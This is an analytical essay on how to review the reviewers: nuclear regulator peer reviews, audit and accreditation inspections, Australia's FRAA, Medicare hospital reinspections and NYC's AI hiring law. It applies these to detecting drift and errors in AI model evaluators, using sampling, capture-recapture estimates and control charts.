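An IRRS team is well placed to find a missing law or an understaffed inspectorate, but less likely to notice inspectors who have gradually become lenient while following the rules. Reviewers watch some inspections but don't repeat them, so they can't estimate how many problems inspectors miss. They also compare the regulator mainly with a standard rather than with its own past, so a regulator could decline quite a lot and still meet the standard.

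### When a country ignores the review

The IAEA sent a mission to Japan in 2007, four years before the Fukushima nuclear accident. The mission called on Japan to create a more powerful and independent regulator, but Japan ignored the recommendation, according to the Kyiv Post. After another mission in 2016, a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team told the Associated Press (2016) that the 2007 mission had also raised problems with inspections, and that Japan had never acted on them.

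The reviewers had identified a serious weakness in time for Japan to act on it, though nobody can know whether a better regulator would have prevented the accident. The IAEA could not make Japan act, and its guidelines still leave that decision entirely to the country. Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, and the IAEA reported significant progress after a follow-up visit in 2020.

European Union law removes some of this freedom. Article 8e of *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), as it stood at the end of 2020, requires member states to assess their nuclear regulators and national frameworks, and to invite an international peer review, at least every ten years. IRRS has become the "preferred choice" for these peer reviews, according to two IAEA officials interviewed in NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*.

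The peer review has to cover only "relevant segments" of the framework and the regulator, so a government has some room to steer reviewers away from an awkward subject. The outcome goes to the Commission and the other member states, but Article 8e does not require the government to publish it or act on it. The same article also requires countries to peer review one technical topic at nuclear installations at least every six years, and there governments must ensure both publication and suitable follow-up. It is odd to demand more after a review of the installations than after a review of their regulator.

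### Reviews that end in a rating

American government auditors are peer reviewed far more often, and each review ends in a rating. Federal inspectors general must have a review at least every three years by reviewers independent of their office, according to GAO's *Peer Review Reports*. The reviewers assess whether the office's system for controlling audit quality is well designed and whether staff follow it.

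GAO's *External Peer Review* defines the three possible ratings. "Pass" means the system gives reasonable assurance that audits meet professional standards and the law. "Pass with deficiencies" means the system gives that assurance except for problems the report describes. "Fail" means the problems are too significant for the system to give that assurance.

A rating is easy for outsiders to understand, and an agency would find it hard to explain away a "fail". But three grades are too few to show most drift. An office could go from excellent to barely acceptable and pass both times. The accompanying comments are more informative. Ben Nelson of GAO told Federal News Network that peer reviewers had passed GAO, closed seven suggestions from earlier reviews and made three new ones. Someone checking for decline should see whether reviewers keep making the same suggestion.

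The reviewers can also examine work that an ordinary quality check might miss. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits military contractors, reports that they found no exceptions among the audits it had terminated or the reports it had reissued. Checking such work is a good way to detect independence drift, because pressure from a contractor may cause an auditor to stop an audit halfway, and a reviewer who reads only finished reports won't see it.

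### Peers with something to lose

Accreditation bodies check that laboratories, inspection companies and certifiers are competent. They review one another against ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for such bodies. Reviewers study documents, watch the accreditation body assess an organization on site, and examine how it makes its decisions, according to *Peer evaluator*, from IAAC, the cooperation of accreditation bodies in the Americas. UKAS, the British accreditation body, is due for such a review every four years. More than ten evaluators spend at least a week on site.

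These peers have a reason to be strict. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, says that each signatory to the international agreement between accreditation bodies must recognise results from laboratories that the others have accredited. If the French accreditation body became careless, ENAC would have to accept test results from bad French laboratories. A nuclear regulator that is too lenient with a foreign regulator faces no similar consequence unless there is an accident near the border.

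The incentive is imperfect, because expelling a member would disrupt trade, and today's reviewer may be under review next year. AI evaluators could still copy the idea. If several of them agreed to rely on each other's test results, each would want to know whether the others' tests were any good.

### Australia's longer cycle

Australian law originally required FRAA to assess both financial regulators every two years (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). A royal commission (a public inquiry) into misconduct in the financial industry had recommended reports at least that often. After FRAA's first reviews, the government announced in the 2023–24 budget that it wanted reviews every five years instead.

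The change took two attempts. A 2023 bill proposed it, and the Governance Institute, a professional association, objected, according to ifa's *Maintain biennial reviews of regulators*. Parliament passed a new bill in November 2025, and FRAA must now report on both regulators by 30 June 2028 and then once every five financial years.

The Australian Government (2026) argues that longer gaps between reviews allow more thorough reviews and give regulators time to act on the previous one. The second argument is quite strong, because reviewers who return before a regulator has finished its changes will mostly find the same problems again. But the government could have dealt with this by alternating full reviews with short follow-up visits, as the IAEA does.

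Opposition senators called the change irresponsible, pointing to the failures of two investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian, in which more than 12,000 Australians lost over A$1 billion in retirement savings, according to Financial Newswire's *Govt, Green Senators back less oversight of ASIC, APRA*. Their objection to the timing is reasonable, since doubts about a regulator are a bad reason to review it less. It is less clear that a review every two years would have helped those savers. FRAA can't comment on individual enforcement cases or order a regulator to do anything, according to Kavanagh's *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed*.

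The same law weakened the best argument for a dedicated supervisor. FRAA is no longer required to have members between reviews, and it plans to get a new panel before the next reviews begin. A small secretariat remains in the Treasury. The new members can read the old reports, but they may have to learn much of the subject from scratch, as a state auditor would.

### What a long interval costs

Suppose an evaluator is reviewed every T months and drift starts at a random moment between two reviews. On average, the drift will go unexamined for T/2 months. The reviewers then have to write their report, and three months seems a fair allowance for that. The IAEA team that visited Japan in 2026 finished on 6 February, and the IAEA sent its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

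AI capabilities also change a lot during the delay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/4) over a delay of d months.

| Time between reviews | Average wait for a review | Average delay including the report | Longest delay | Growth in task length over the average delay |
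|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | About 5 times |
| 3 years | 18 months | 21 months | 39 months | About 38 times |
| 10 years | 60 months | 63 months | 123 months | About 55,000 times |

The last figure is not a forecast, since the trend may not continue for five more years, but the first two are bad enough. Suppose an AI evaluator's tests stop working properly when models can do tasks that take a person one hour. With yearly reviews, models will typically be able to do tasks of about five hours before anyone reads a report about the problem. With reviews every three years, they will be able to do tasks that take a full working week. In half of all cases, the delay will be longer than average and the growth even larger.

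A good evaluator will write harder tests as models improve, so longer tasks don't automatically make an evaluator worse. But when models change this quickly, evaluators have to keep changing their methods, and every change can introduce an error.

If reviewers need three months to report, an evaluator would need a review every two months to keep the average delay down to one doubling, or four months. No team of 20 visiting experts could review that often. If the report took two weeks, a review every seven months would be enough. Anyone who wants faster reviews of AI evaluators should therefore start by shortening the time it takes to write them up. Reviewers could publish a two-page report on the main problems within days and the details later.

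This assumes that the next review finds the drift. If each review has a probability p of finding it, the average wait is T × (1/p − 1/2). At p = 1 this is T/2 again, but at p = 1/2 it is three times that. A yearly review with a one-in-two chance of finding drift therefore finds it after 18 months on average, the same as a perfect review every three years.

This gives a way to test the Australian government's claim that fewer but more thorough reviews are just as good. A perfect review every five years finds drift after 30 months on average. A review every two years does equally well if it catches about 57 percent of drift each time, so if the old reviews caught more than that, even perfect new ones would be slower. The calculation slightly favors the old system because it assumes that a problem missed once is just as likely to be found next time. Reviewers who miss something because they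 don't understand it will probably miss it again, whereas a more thorough review might catch it.

More frequent reviews cost more. Suppose a review costs C, drift starts about once every D months, each month of unexamined drift does h worth of harm, and reviews are T months apart. The cost per month is then roughly C/T for the reviews plus hT/(2D) for the drift. This total is lowest when T is the square root of 2CD/h. For example, if a review costs $500,000, drift starts about every five years, and each month of it does $100,000 of harm, the best interval is about two years. If the harm is four times as great, the best interval is about one year.

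The formula is only approximate, and nobody knows h precisely for an AI evaluator. But the interval depends on the square root of h, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two. The formula also suggests that using one interval for every evaluator makes little sense. An evaluator whose tests help decide whether a company releases a dangerous model needs more frequent reviews than one that ranks chatbots by politeness.

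### Fixed dates and triggers

An event can also trigger a review. Besides a review every ten years, the Euratom directive requires a member state to invite a peer review "without undue delay" after an accident serious enough to call for off-site emergency measures or measures to protect the public. In Australia, the Treasurer can request an extra report from FRAA at any time.

Triggered reviews focus on places where there is already reason to worry, and they can start before the next scheduled review. Their main weakness is that a missed problem seldom triggers a review. At Davis-Besse, the green ratings gave the NRC no reason to review its own inspections. A scheduled review might have missed the problem too, but someone would at least have checked the inspections.

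Triggers for a review work better when they don't depend on anyone noticing a failure. A review could start when an evaluator changes its main test method, loses a third of its staff in a year, or begins to get most of its money from a new source. For an AI evaluator, it could also start when a model gets nearly full marks on the test set, because the test can no longer measure further progress. These events are easy to observe and may come before any bad judgment. The evaluator and reviewer should agree on the triggers in advance so that they don't argue later about whether one has occurred.

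Triggers work best in addition to a fixed date. If nobody notices that an evaluator has met a trigger, or the evaluator hides it, the scheduled review still happens. A fixed date is less useful when reviewers want to see how staff behave on an ordinary day, because everybody can prepare for it. Preparation is fine when reviewers want to examine laws and manuals, and the IAEA wants its hosts to prepare thoroughly.

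A reviewer can keep visits unpredictable by making one in every calendar year, on a randomly chosen date. The average wait for the next visit then rises from six months to seven, which seems a small increase in return for surprise. Choosing dates completely at random, with an average of one visit a year, would be a mistake, because some gaps would be very long and would raise the average wait to twelve months.

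### Who reviews the reviewer of the reviewer?

If evaluators need reviewing because their mistakes stay hidden, their reviewers should need it for the same reason, as should the people who review those reviewers, and so on. The chain either ends with a body that nobody checks or continues until the money runs out.

One reply is that the chain of reviewers can loop back on itself. GAO, for example, writes the standards for American government auditors and must also undergo an external peer review, according to GAO's *2023 Peer Review* (2023). In 2024, the inspector general of the Government Publishing Office, which produces official documents, reviewed the office of GAO's own inspector general and gave it a "pass". Similarly, in accreditation, regional groups organise reviews of national accreditation bodies, but each group must first pass an external evaluation, according to IAF and ILAC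 (2023), the two international associations that have since merged. The groups are then re-evaluated every four years, according to IAAC's *International recognition*.

In 2024, the IAEA let an IRRS team review the agency's internal radiation safety regulation for the first time, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The mission did not test how well IRRS teams review other regulators.

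The chain of reviewers also doesn't need to be very long. Suppose an evaluator misses 20 problems, a reviewer finds half of them, and a second reviewer finds half of the rest. Five are left, and a third reviewer would find only two or three more. At some point another review finds too little to be worth doing. But this works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Three reviewers with the same training may miss the same 20 problems. The second reviewer should therefore be a different kind of reviewer from the first, such as a state auditor after a team of peers.

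Another reply is to publish the evidence. Anyone who doubts the reviewer can then check the conclusion against the data, including people with a motive to find mistakes. This is harder for AI evaluators, because their evidence may contain trade secrets or show people how to misuse a model. They could still publish their methods and error rates, and let a few outsiders see the rest in confidence.

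Legislatures and courts provide the final check. They have powers that no reviewer has, though they are no better at judging safety than the experts below them. A legislature can change an agency's budget, rewrite its duties or close it, and voters can remove the legislators. A court can decide whether the agency obeyed the law, but only if somebody brings a case, and an inspector can do a poor job without breaking the law.

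Legislatures can also weaken the reviews below them. In 2021, Australia's parliament set up an expert body to do what its own committees often could not. In 2025, it voted, over the opposition's objections, to have that body report less than half as often.

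## Repeating a sample of the evaluator's work

To find out how many problems inspectors miss, reviewers have to repeat some of the inspectors' work, because neither the NRC's metrics nor the IAEA's visiting experts can show this. Even a small sample can reveal a lot if reviewers choose it properly and interpret it carefully.

### Choosing the cases and redoing the work

Reviewers start by defining the population, meaning every past case they want to draw conclusions about. For an AI evaluator, this might be every model evaluation it finished or abandoned in the last two years. The list must include cases where the evaluator reported no problem, since it may well have missed one. It should also come from records that the evaluator can't easily edit, such as invoices. Before looking at any case, reviewers should write down what will count as an error.

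The reviewers then draw a random sample in which every case has the same chance of selection. Someone outside the evaluator should make the draw and keep it secret. Staff who know which files the reviewers want can tidy them up, as happened when the US audit watchdog's inspection plans leaked to KPMG.

A random sample may contain none of the most dangerous cases, so reviewers usually add a second sample chosen for risk. They must keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose an evaluator has handled 1,000 cases, with errors in 30 percent of the 100 riskiest and 2 percent of the rest, for a true error rate of 4.8 percent. Reviewers who check 60 random cases and 20 of the 100 riskiest will find about three errors in the first sample and six in the second. Combining the samples gives 9 errors in 80 cases, or 11 percent, more than twice the true rate.

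The second team should do the work without seeing the first team's results. People who have read the first report tend to check what is in it, so they are likely to overlook problems it missed. Ideally both teams examine the same thing. This is easier with AI models than with hospitals, because a developer can store a model unchanged for a year. A model may still answer differently from one run to the next, so reviewers should repeat a test several times before they call a different result an error.

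If the reviewers disagree with the evaluator, a third person should look at the evidence, preferably without knowing which team reached which conclusion, and decide whether the evaluator was wrong, the reviewers were wrong, or the case changed in between. Without this step, the reviewers' mistakes count against the evaluator. For example, if an evaluator made no errors in 60 cases but the reviewers wrongly see a problem in one case out of 20, they will report about three missed problems that don't exist.

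### How many cases are enough?

If a share p of cases contains an error, each case drawn at random is free of error with probability 1 − p, and all n cases in a sample are free of error with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error, reviewers need to repeat 29 cases if 10 percent of all cases contain one, 59 if 5 percent do, and 299 if 1 percent do.

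The formula assumes that the evaluator has done many more evaluations than the reviewers sample. If the evaluator has done only a few, reviewers can redo fewer of them, but these make up a larger share of the total. For example, if an evaluator has done 40 evaluations and two are wrong, reviewers must redo 31 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error.

If reviewers redo 60 of an evaluator's cases and find no errors, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate is no higher than about 5 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.) If 5 percent of the evaluator's cases were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. An evaluator that handles 1,000 cases a year could therefore get nearly 50 of them wrong and still pass this test.

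The miss rate is even harder to estimate, because it is a share of real problems rather than of all cases. If one case in ten contains a real problem, a sample of 60 contains about six. Even if the evaluator reported all six, the same calculation with n = 6 gives an upper bound of 39 percent. So an evaluator could make no errors on 60 repeated cases and still be missing more than a third of real problems overall. To lower the bound to 10 percent, the reviewers would need about 29 cases with real problems, or about 290 cases in all.

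Few reviewers have the resources for that. One option that takes less work is to plant cases with faults the reviewers already know, so that every planted case tests whether the evaluator notices a problem. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Two teams that have worked separately can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many problems neither found. Say the first team finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 problems are half of all there are, so the total is 30. As a formula, the estimate is

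total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different problems, so an estimated five remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the first team is the evaluator, it found 20 of an estimated 30 problems, so its estimated miss rate is one third.

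The estimate is too low if the teams share blind spots. Suppose there are 40 problems, 20 obvious and 20 subtle. Each team finds 80 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones, or 20 in all. About 14 will be on both lists, mostly obvious ones, so the formula gives a total of about 29. The teams have found 26 different problems and would conclude that three remain unseen, when 14 do.

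Problems that neither team could find don't affect the estimate. If both teams test a model only in English, for example, none of the three numbers can include problems that occur only in other languages.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. One team might check the wiring while the other checks the medicines, so their lists hardly overlap, or a team might list problems that aren't real. But if two teams have the same training and checklist, they will probably miss many of the same problems, and it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

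### Medicare's second inspections of hospitals

In 2021, 82 percent of the hospitals in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, relied on private accreditors for their routine inspections. A hospital that passes counts as meeting the federal rules. To check the accreditors, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) used to have state inspectors fully reinspect a sample of hospitals and other providers. The inspectors came within 60 days of the accreditor's visit and did not know what the accreditor had found.

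The latest results are in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). CMS summarises them as a disparity rate, the share of all second inspections in which the state found a serious problem and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable. An accreditor gets credit for reporting a problem even if it rated it as less serious than the state did. But if it fails to match any one of the serious problems the state found, the whole inspection counts against it.

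The table covers the year to September 2019, the last full year of second inspections. The final column is the number of facilities where the accreditor missed something, divided by the number where the state found something serious.

| Type of facility | Second inspections | State found a serious problem | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, where the state found something |
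|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals (mostly small and rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |

A disparity rate depends on how common serious problems are as well as on how often inspectors miss them, so it is a poor way to compare inspectors of different kinds of facility. Accreditors' disparity rate for home health agencies is a fifth of their rate for hospitals, mainly because the states seldom found serious problems at home health agencies. Where the states did find some, accreditors had missed at least one just as often as in hospitals.

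The 88 percent figure for hospitals probably overstates how often accreditors miss serious problems. If an accreditor finds a broken fire door and the hospital repairs it within a month, the state inspector has nothing to find, so the comparison tends to leave out problems that the accreditor caught. The number of hospitals with a serious problem when the accreditor visited could be as low as 48 or as high as all 99, so the accreditor missed something at between 42 and 88 percent of them. This range assumes that the state inspectors were right and that the problems they found already existed when the accreditor visited.

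The all-or-nothing rule also makes the figures look worse. State inspectors made 960 fire-safety citations in hospitals in 2019 and early 2020. CMS's figures for the most commonly missed categories imply that accreditors missed about 335 of these, or 35 percent. If an accreditor has a 35 percent chance of missing each problem, it will miss at least one problem in 88 percent of hospitals that have five. So accreditors could do very badly when results are counted by hospital, even if they found about two thirds of the problems.

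Fire-safety findings are also fairly good evidence because a hospital is unlikely to lose its sprinklers in 60 days. Accreditors missed 53 of the 165 sprinkler citations, or 32 percent. CMS publishes a disparity rate of only 5.52 percent for sprinklers because it divides the 53 by all 960 fire-safety citations. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret a rate like this.

CMS doesn't publish a rate based on fewer than five inspections, but five is still very few. In early 2020, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of hospitals, had a disparity rate of 100 percent for psychiatric hospitals, because it missed something in all five. Even if its true rate were 55 percent, this would happen about one time in 20.

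CMS also argues, mistakenly, that small samples may produce higher disparity rates because 12 misses are 16 percent of 77 inspections but 32 percent of 38. Half as many inspections should yield about half as many misses. A small sample makes the rate less reliable, but the result can be too low as well as too high. In early 2020, the rate for hospitals rose to 45 percent while the rate for surgery centres fell to 18 percent.

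CMS suspended the second inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a rule issued in June 2026, ends them permanently from June 2027. State inspectors will instead accompany and observe the accreditor's team, a change partly meant to reduce the burden on hospitals, according to the Missouri Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes Changes To Requirements for Accrediting Organizations* (2026).

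The new measure is the process disparity rate. If the accreditor's team should examine 100 Medicare requirements and the observers see it examine 75, the rate is 25 percent. In a pilot in 2018 and 2019, the average over 11 hospital inspections was 10 percent. This figure can't be compared directly with the 42 percent, because the new rate counts only the requirements a team fails to examine, and a team that examined every requirement but got half of them wrong would have a rate of zero.

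Observation does spare the hospital a second visit, so nothing can change between visits, and observers may see why a team overlooks something. But observation can miss weaknesses that reinspection would reveal, as it did in some states' nursing homes. Accreditors will also have an extra reason to be careful while observers are present, because those with poor results must publish a plan of correction, according to a CMS memo (2026).

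CMS should have kept a few repeat inspections to test whether accreditors with good process scores miss fewer problems. Accreditors inspect more than 9,000 providers a year, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026), so 60 repeat inspections would cover less than 1 percent. If all 60 were in hospitals, where the states found serious problems about half the time, roughly 30 would show whether the accreditor had missed a serious problem.

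### Inspecting the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits and review the work behind them. They don't audit the companies again, and they know what the firm concluded, so this is only partial re-performance.

Part I.A of the inspection report contains the most serious findings, which are cases where the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The opinion may still have been correct, and an auditor that gathered plenty of evidence may still have overlooked a fraud that a second audit would find. The deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding, therefore does not measure how often auditors miss problems.

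For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the combined rate was 26 percent in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. In 2025, Deloitte and EY were each at 5 percent, PwC at 9 and KPMG at 13. Two smaller firms did much worse, with 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton.

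The PCAOB chooses most of these audits for risk and only some at random. If it recognises risk well, the rate for all of a firm's audits is presumably lower. The samples are also small. PwC's 9 percent is six audits out of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Even if the 64 had been chosen at random, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 19 percent.

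Chance can hardly explain the combined fall from 20 to 8 percent, though. If the PCAOB inspected about as many audits at each of the other three firms as at PwC, the total was around 250, and a random 12-point drop would be extremely unlikely. Either the auditors improved, the PCAOB picked easier audits, or its inspectors became more lenient.

There are reasons to be suspicious of this improvement. The rate would have been 17 percent if the trend since 2022 had continued, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The article also notes that the PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but not this one. Accounting Today reports that the results came from a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program".

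On the other hand, PCAOB inspectors faulted 66 percent of the audits of brokerage firms that they inspected in 2025, after more than 75 percent in 2024 (Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). That sample was 103 audits by 61 firms (King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits*, 2026). These high rates make general leniency less likely, although inspectors could still have gone easier on the Big Four.

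The PCAOB could test whether its inspectors' standard has changed by giving its present inspectors a batch of audits from 2023 without telling them what their predecessors had concluded. If they found far fewer deficiencies, the standard has changed. The PCAOB could also publish the results for the random audits separately to show whether the choice of audits affects the results.

*PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the audit profession's own association, the Center for Audit Quality, cautions that the inspection reports are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, but also treats the falling rates as a sign of meaningful progress. These claims are compatible, since a measure that can't show how good a firm is may still show whether it is improving. But it can show improvement only if the inspectors and the choice of audits stay comparable from year to year, and it is uncertain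 whether they do.

The way the PCAOB chooses audits to inspect may soon change again. In April 2026, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He added that the PCAOB might then inspect more audits. Firms know their own weaknesses well, so this could improve the risk sample. But a firm could steer inspectors away from a bad audit by rating it as safe, and the PCAOB would need a decent random sample to detect this.

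### New York's law on AI hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and the department's compliance reviews inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

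State auditors examined 32 companies whose compliance the department had already checked. The department had found minimal non-compliance, but the auditors identified 17 potential violations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Each of the 17 potential violations concerns a particular requirement, and one company can have several, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The violations fall into four groups: the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results. If a company could have at most one violation in each group, the 17 might come from as few as five companies.

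If "minimal" means that the department found one violation, it missed about 94 percent of the total, whether or not that violation was among the 17. This assumes that all 17 are real. If only five are, including the one the department found, its miss rate is 80 percent. If the state auditors were wrong about everything except that one, the department missed nothing. They probably weren't that wrong, so the miss rate is probably high, but nobody can calculate it until someone determines which of the 17 are real. The department refused to investigate the full set, although it may look into some of them.

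Unlike the state inspectors who reinspected hospitals for Medicare, the state auditors presumably knew the result of the department's evaluation, because they were also reviewing it. Someone whose job is to criticise an agency may read a borderline case as a violation, which is another reason to have a third person settle the disagreements.

These results also can't be generalized to all employers in the city. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified them as having published bias audits. The sample therefore excluded employers that use a hiring tool but publish no audit, and those employers are probably the worst offenders.

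The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This isn't very reassuring, because the department relies mainly on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. Complaints that people did make may not have reached the department. When state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, most of their complaints never got there, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

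The calls are stronger evidence than the 17 potential violations because the auditors had planted a complaint in each one. When a complaint went missing, no one could dispute that it had been made.

The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, review bias audits more carefully and get technical help from another city office, but it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

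Without such a process, the department has little basis for saying that non-compliance isn't widespread. It could draw 60 employers at random from all those that hire in the city, ask each whether it uses an automated tool, and verify some of the answers. If 5 percent of these employers were breaking the law, the sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violator. The department would still have to recognise the violation.

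## Detecting changes in method over time and between evaluators

Redoing a sample of an evaluator's work shows how much the evaluator gets wrong today, but not whether it used to do better. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare the evaluator's current work with its past work, which is hard because the things it evaluates change too. If the average score on an AI evaluator's hacking tasks rises from 62 to 72 percent in a year, models may have become better at hacking, or the evaluator may have become better at bringing out skills they already had.

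### Keeping the model fixed

To tell these two explanations apart, an AI evaluator can test a stored copy of an old model again with today's procedure.

Suppose last year's model scored 62 percent under last year's procedure, and this year's model scores 72 percent under this year's. The evaluator runs last year's model through this year's procedure and gets 68. Six of the ten points therefore come from the procedure and four from the new model. The evaluator should also run this year's model through last year's procedure, because the new procedure might help one model more than the other. A result of 66 would mean that the new procedure raises both models' scores by six points.

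This works only if the old model is unchanged. Anyone can store a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it up), but for a closed model the evaluator depends on the developer to keep it available. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that companies that host models may also run them in a compressed form or change their settings. Evaluators should therefore record how they accessed the model.

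If the score has changed, the evaluator has to work out whether the cause was the tasks, the prompts, the tools it gives the model, the scoring or the statistics. It should change one part at a time, starting with the quickest to check. Recalculating last year's statistics with this year's formula takes minutes. Scoring last year's transcripts with this year's grader takes longer, but nobody has to run the model again. The evaluator needs to rerun the old model with new prompts, tools or tasks only after these checks.

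Sometimes the separate effects won't add up to the total. For example, a new prompt that asks for longer reasoning might help only if the evaluator also raises the limit on the length of answers. Neither change would affect the score alone, but together they would raise it. The evaluator should therefore finish by testing the changes in combination.

### Comparing task by task

Suppose the reference set has 200 tasks and the archived model usually passes 60 percent of them. If each task had an independent 60 percent chance of a pass, the standard deviation of the pass rate (the typical size of its random variation) would be

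√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

Quality-control charts often raise an alarm when a result is three standard deviations from normal, which here is about 10 points. If an unchanged model's pass rate fell 7 points, from 60 to 53 percent, the chart would not raise an alarm.

The evaluator can do better by comparing the two runs task by task. Say 22 tasks went from pass to fail, 8 went from fail to pass, and 170 stayed the same. If nothing about the procedure had changed, each of the 30 tasks that switched would have been equally likely to switch either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 is

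p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8)] / 2^30 ≈ 0.016

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 30. So this would happen by luck about one time in 60. The 3.5-point figure treats the tasks as if the evaluator had drawn 200 new ones, but it used the same ones, and most of them came out the same.

The same 7-point fall would be weak evidence of a change if 52 tasks had got worse and 38 had got better. The p-value would then be about 0.17, because so much switching in both directions suggests that the results are mostly noise. Even a p-value of 0.016 is weaker evidence if the evaluator makes many comparisons. With ten reference sets and a run every month, it would see a p-value that low about twice a year when nothing was wrong. The evaluator should run the tasks again before drawing any conclusion.

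The evaluator should also read the transcripts of the 22 tasks. If 15 of the tasks need the same web page and that page has disappeared, the evaluator has found the cause, and the p-value no longer matters much.

An AI model can often pass a task on one run and fail it on another, even when the method hasn't changed. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, attempted each of 79 hacking exercises ten times. One agent had both successes and failures on 57 percent of the exercises, and the other on 49 percent. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs per task seems a reasonable start. The evaluator can then count the tasks whose success rate rose or fell, and apply the same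 exact test.

### Small shifts that last

A method can also drift so slowly that no two runs differ much. A cumulative-sum chart detects this by adding up small deviations. After each monthly run, the evaluator subtracts the result and an allowance for noise from the usual 60 percent, then adds the difference to a running total. If the total would drop below zero, the evaluator sets it to zero.

The usual allowance is half the shift the evaluator wants to detect. For a fall of one standard deviation, or 3.5 points, the allowance is 1.75 points. A common alarm level is four standard deviations, or 14 points.

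| Month | Pass rate | Points below 60 | Less the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 56% | 4 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 58% | 2 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 55% | 5 | 3.25 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 57% | 3 | 1.25 | 8.25 |
| 6 | 55% | 5 | 3.25 | 11.50 |
| 7 | 56% | 4 | 2.25 | 13.75 |
| 8 | 55% | 5 | 3.25 | 17.00 |

No single month looks alarming, but the total passes 14 in month 8. Eight months is about the average time this method takes to detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation. An alarm set at three standard deviations would take about 44 months on average to detect the same fall. If nothing changes, the cumulative chart gives a false alarm about once in 340 runs. A second running total can detect rises, which matter just as much.

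The evaluator must not keep updating its baseline. If it replaced the 60 percent each January with the previous year's average, the figure could fall two points every year, probably without ever triggering an alarm.

### When graders disagree

Many AI evaluators now use a language model to mark other models' answers, and check its marking by having a person mark some of the same answers. Suppose the model and the person mark the same 100 answers.

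| | Automated grader: safe | Automated grader: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| Human: unsafe | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, but a grader that marked every answer safe without reading it would also agree with the human on 88.

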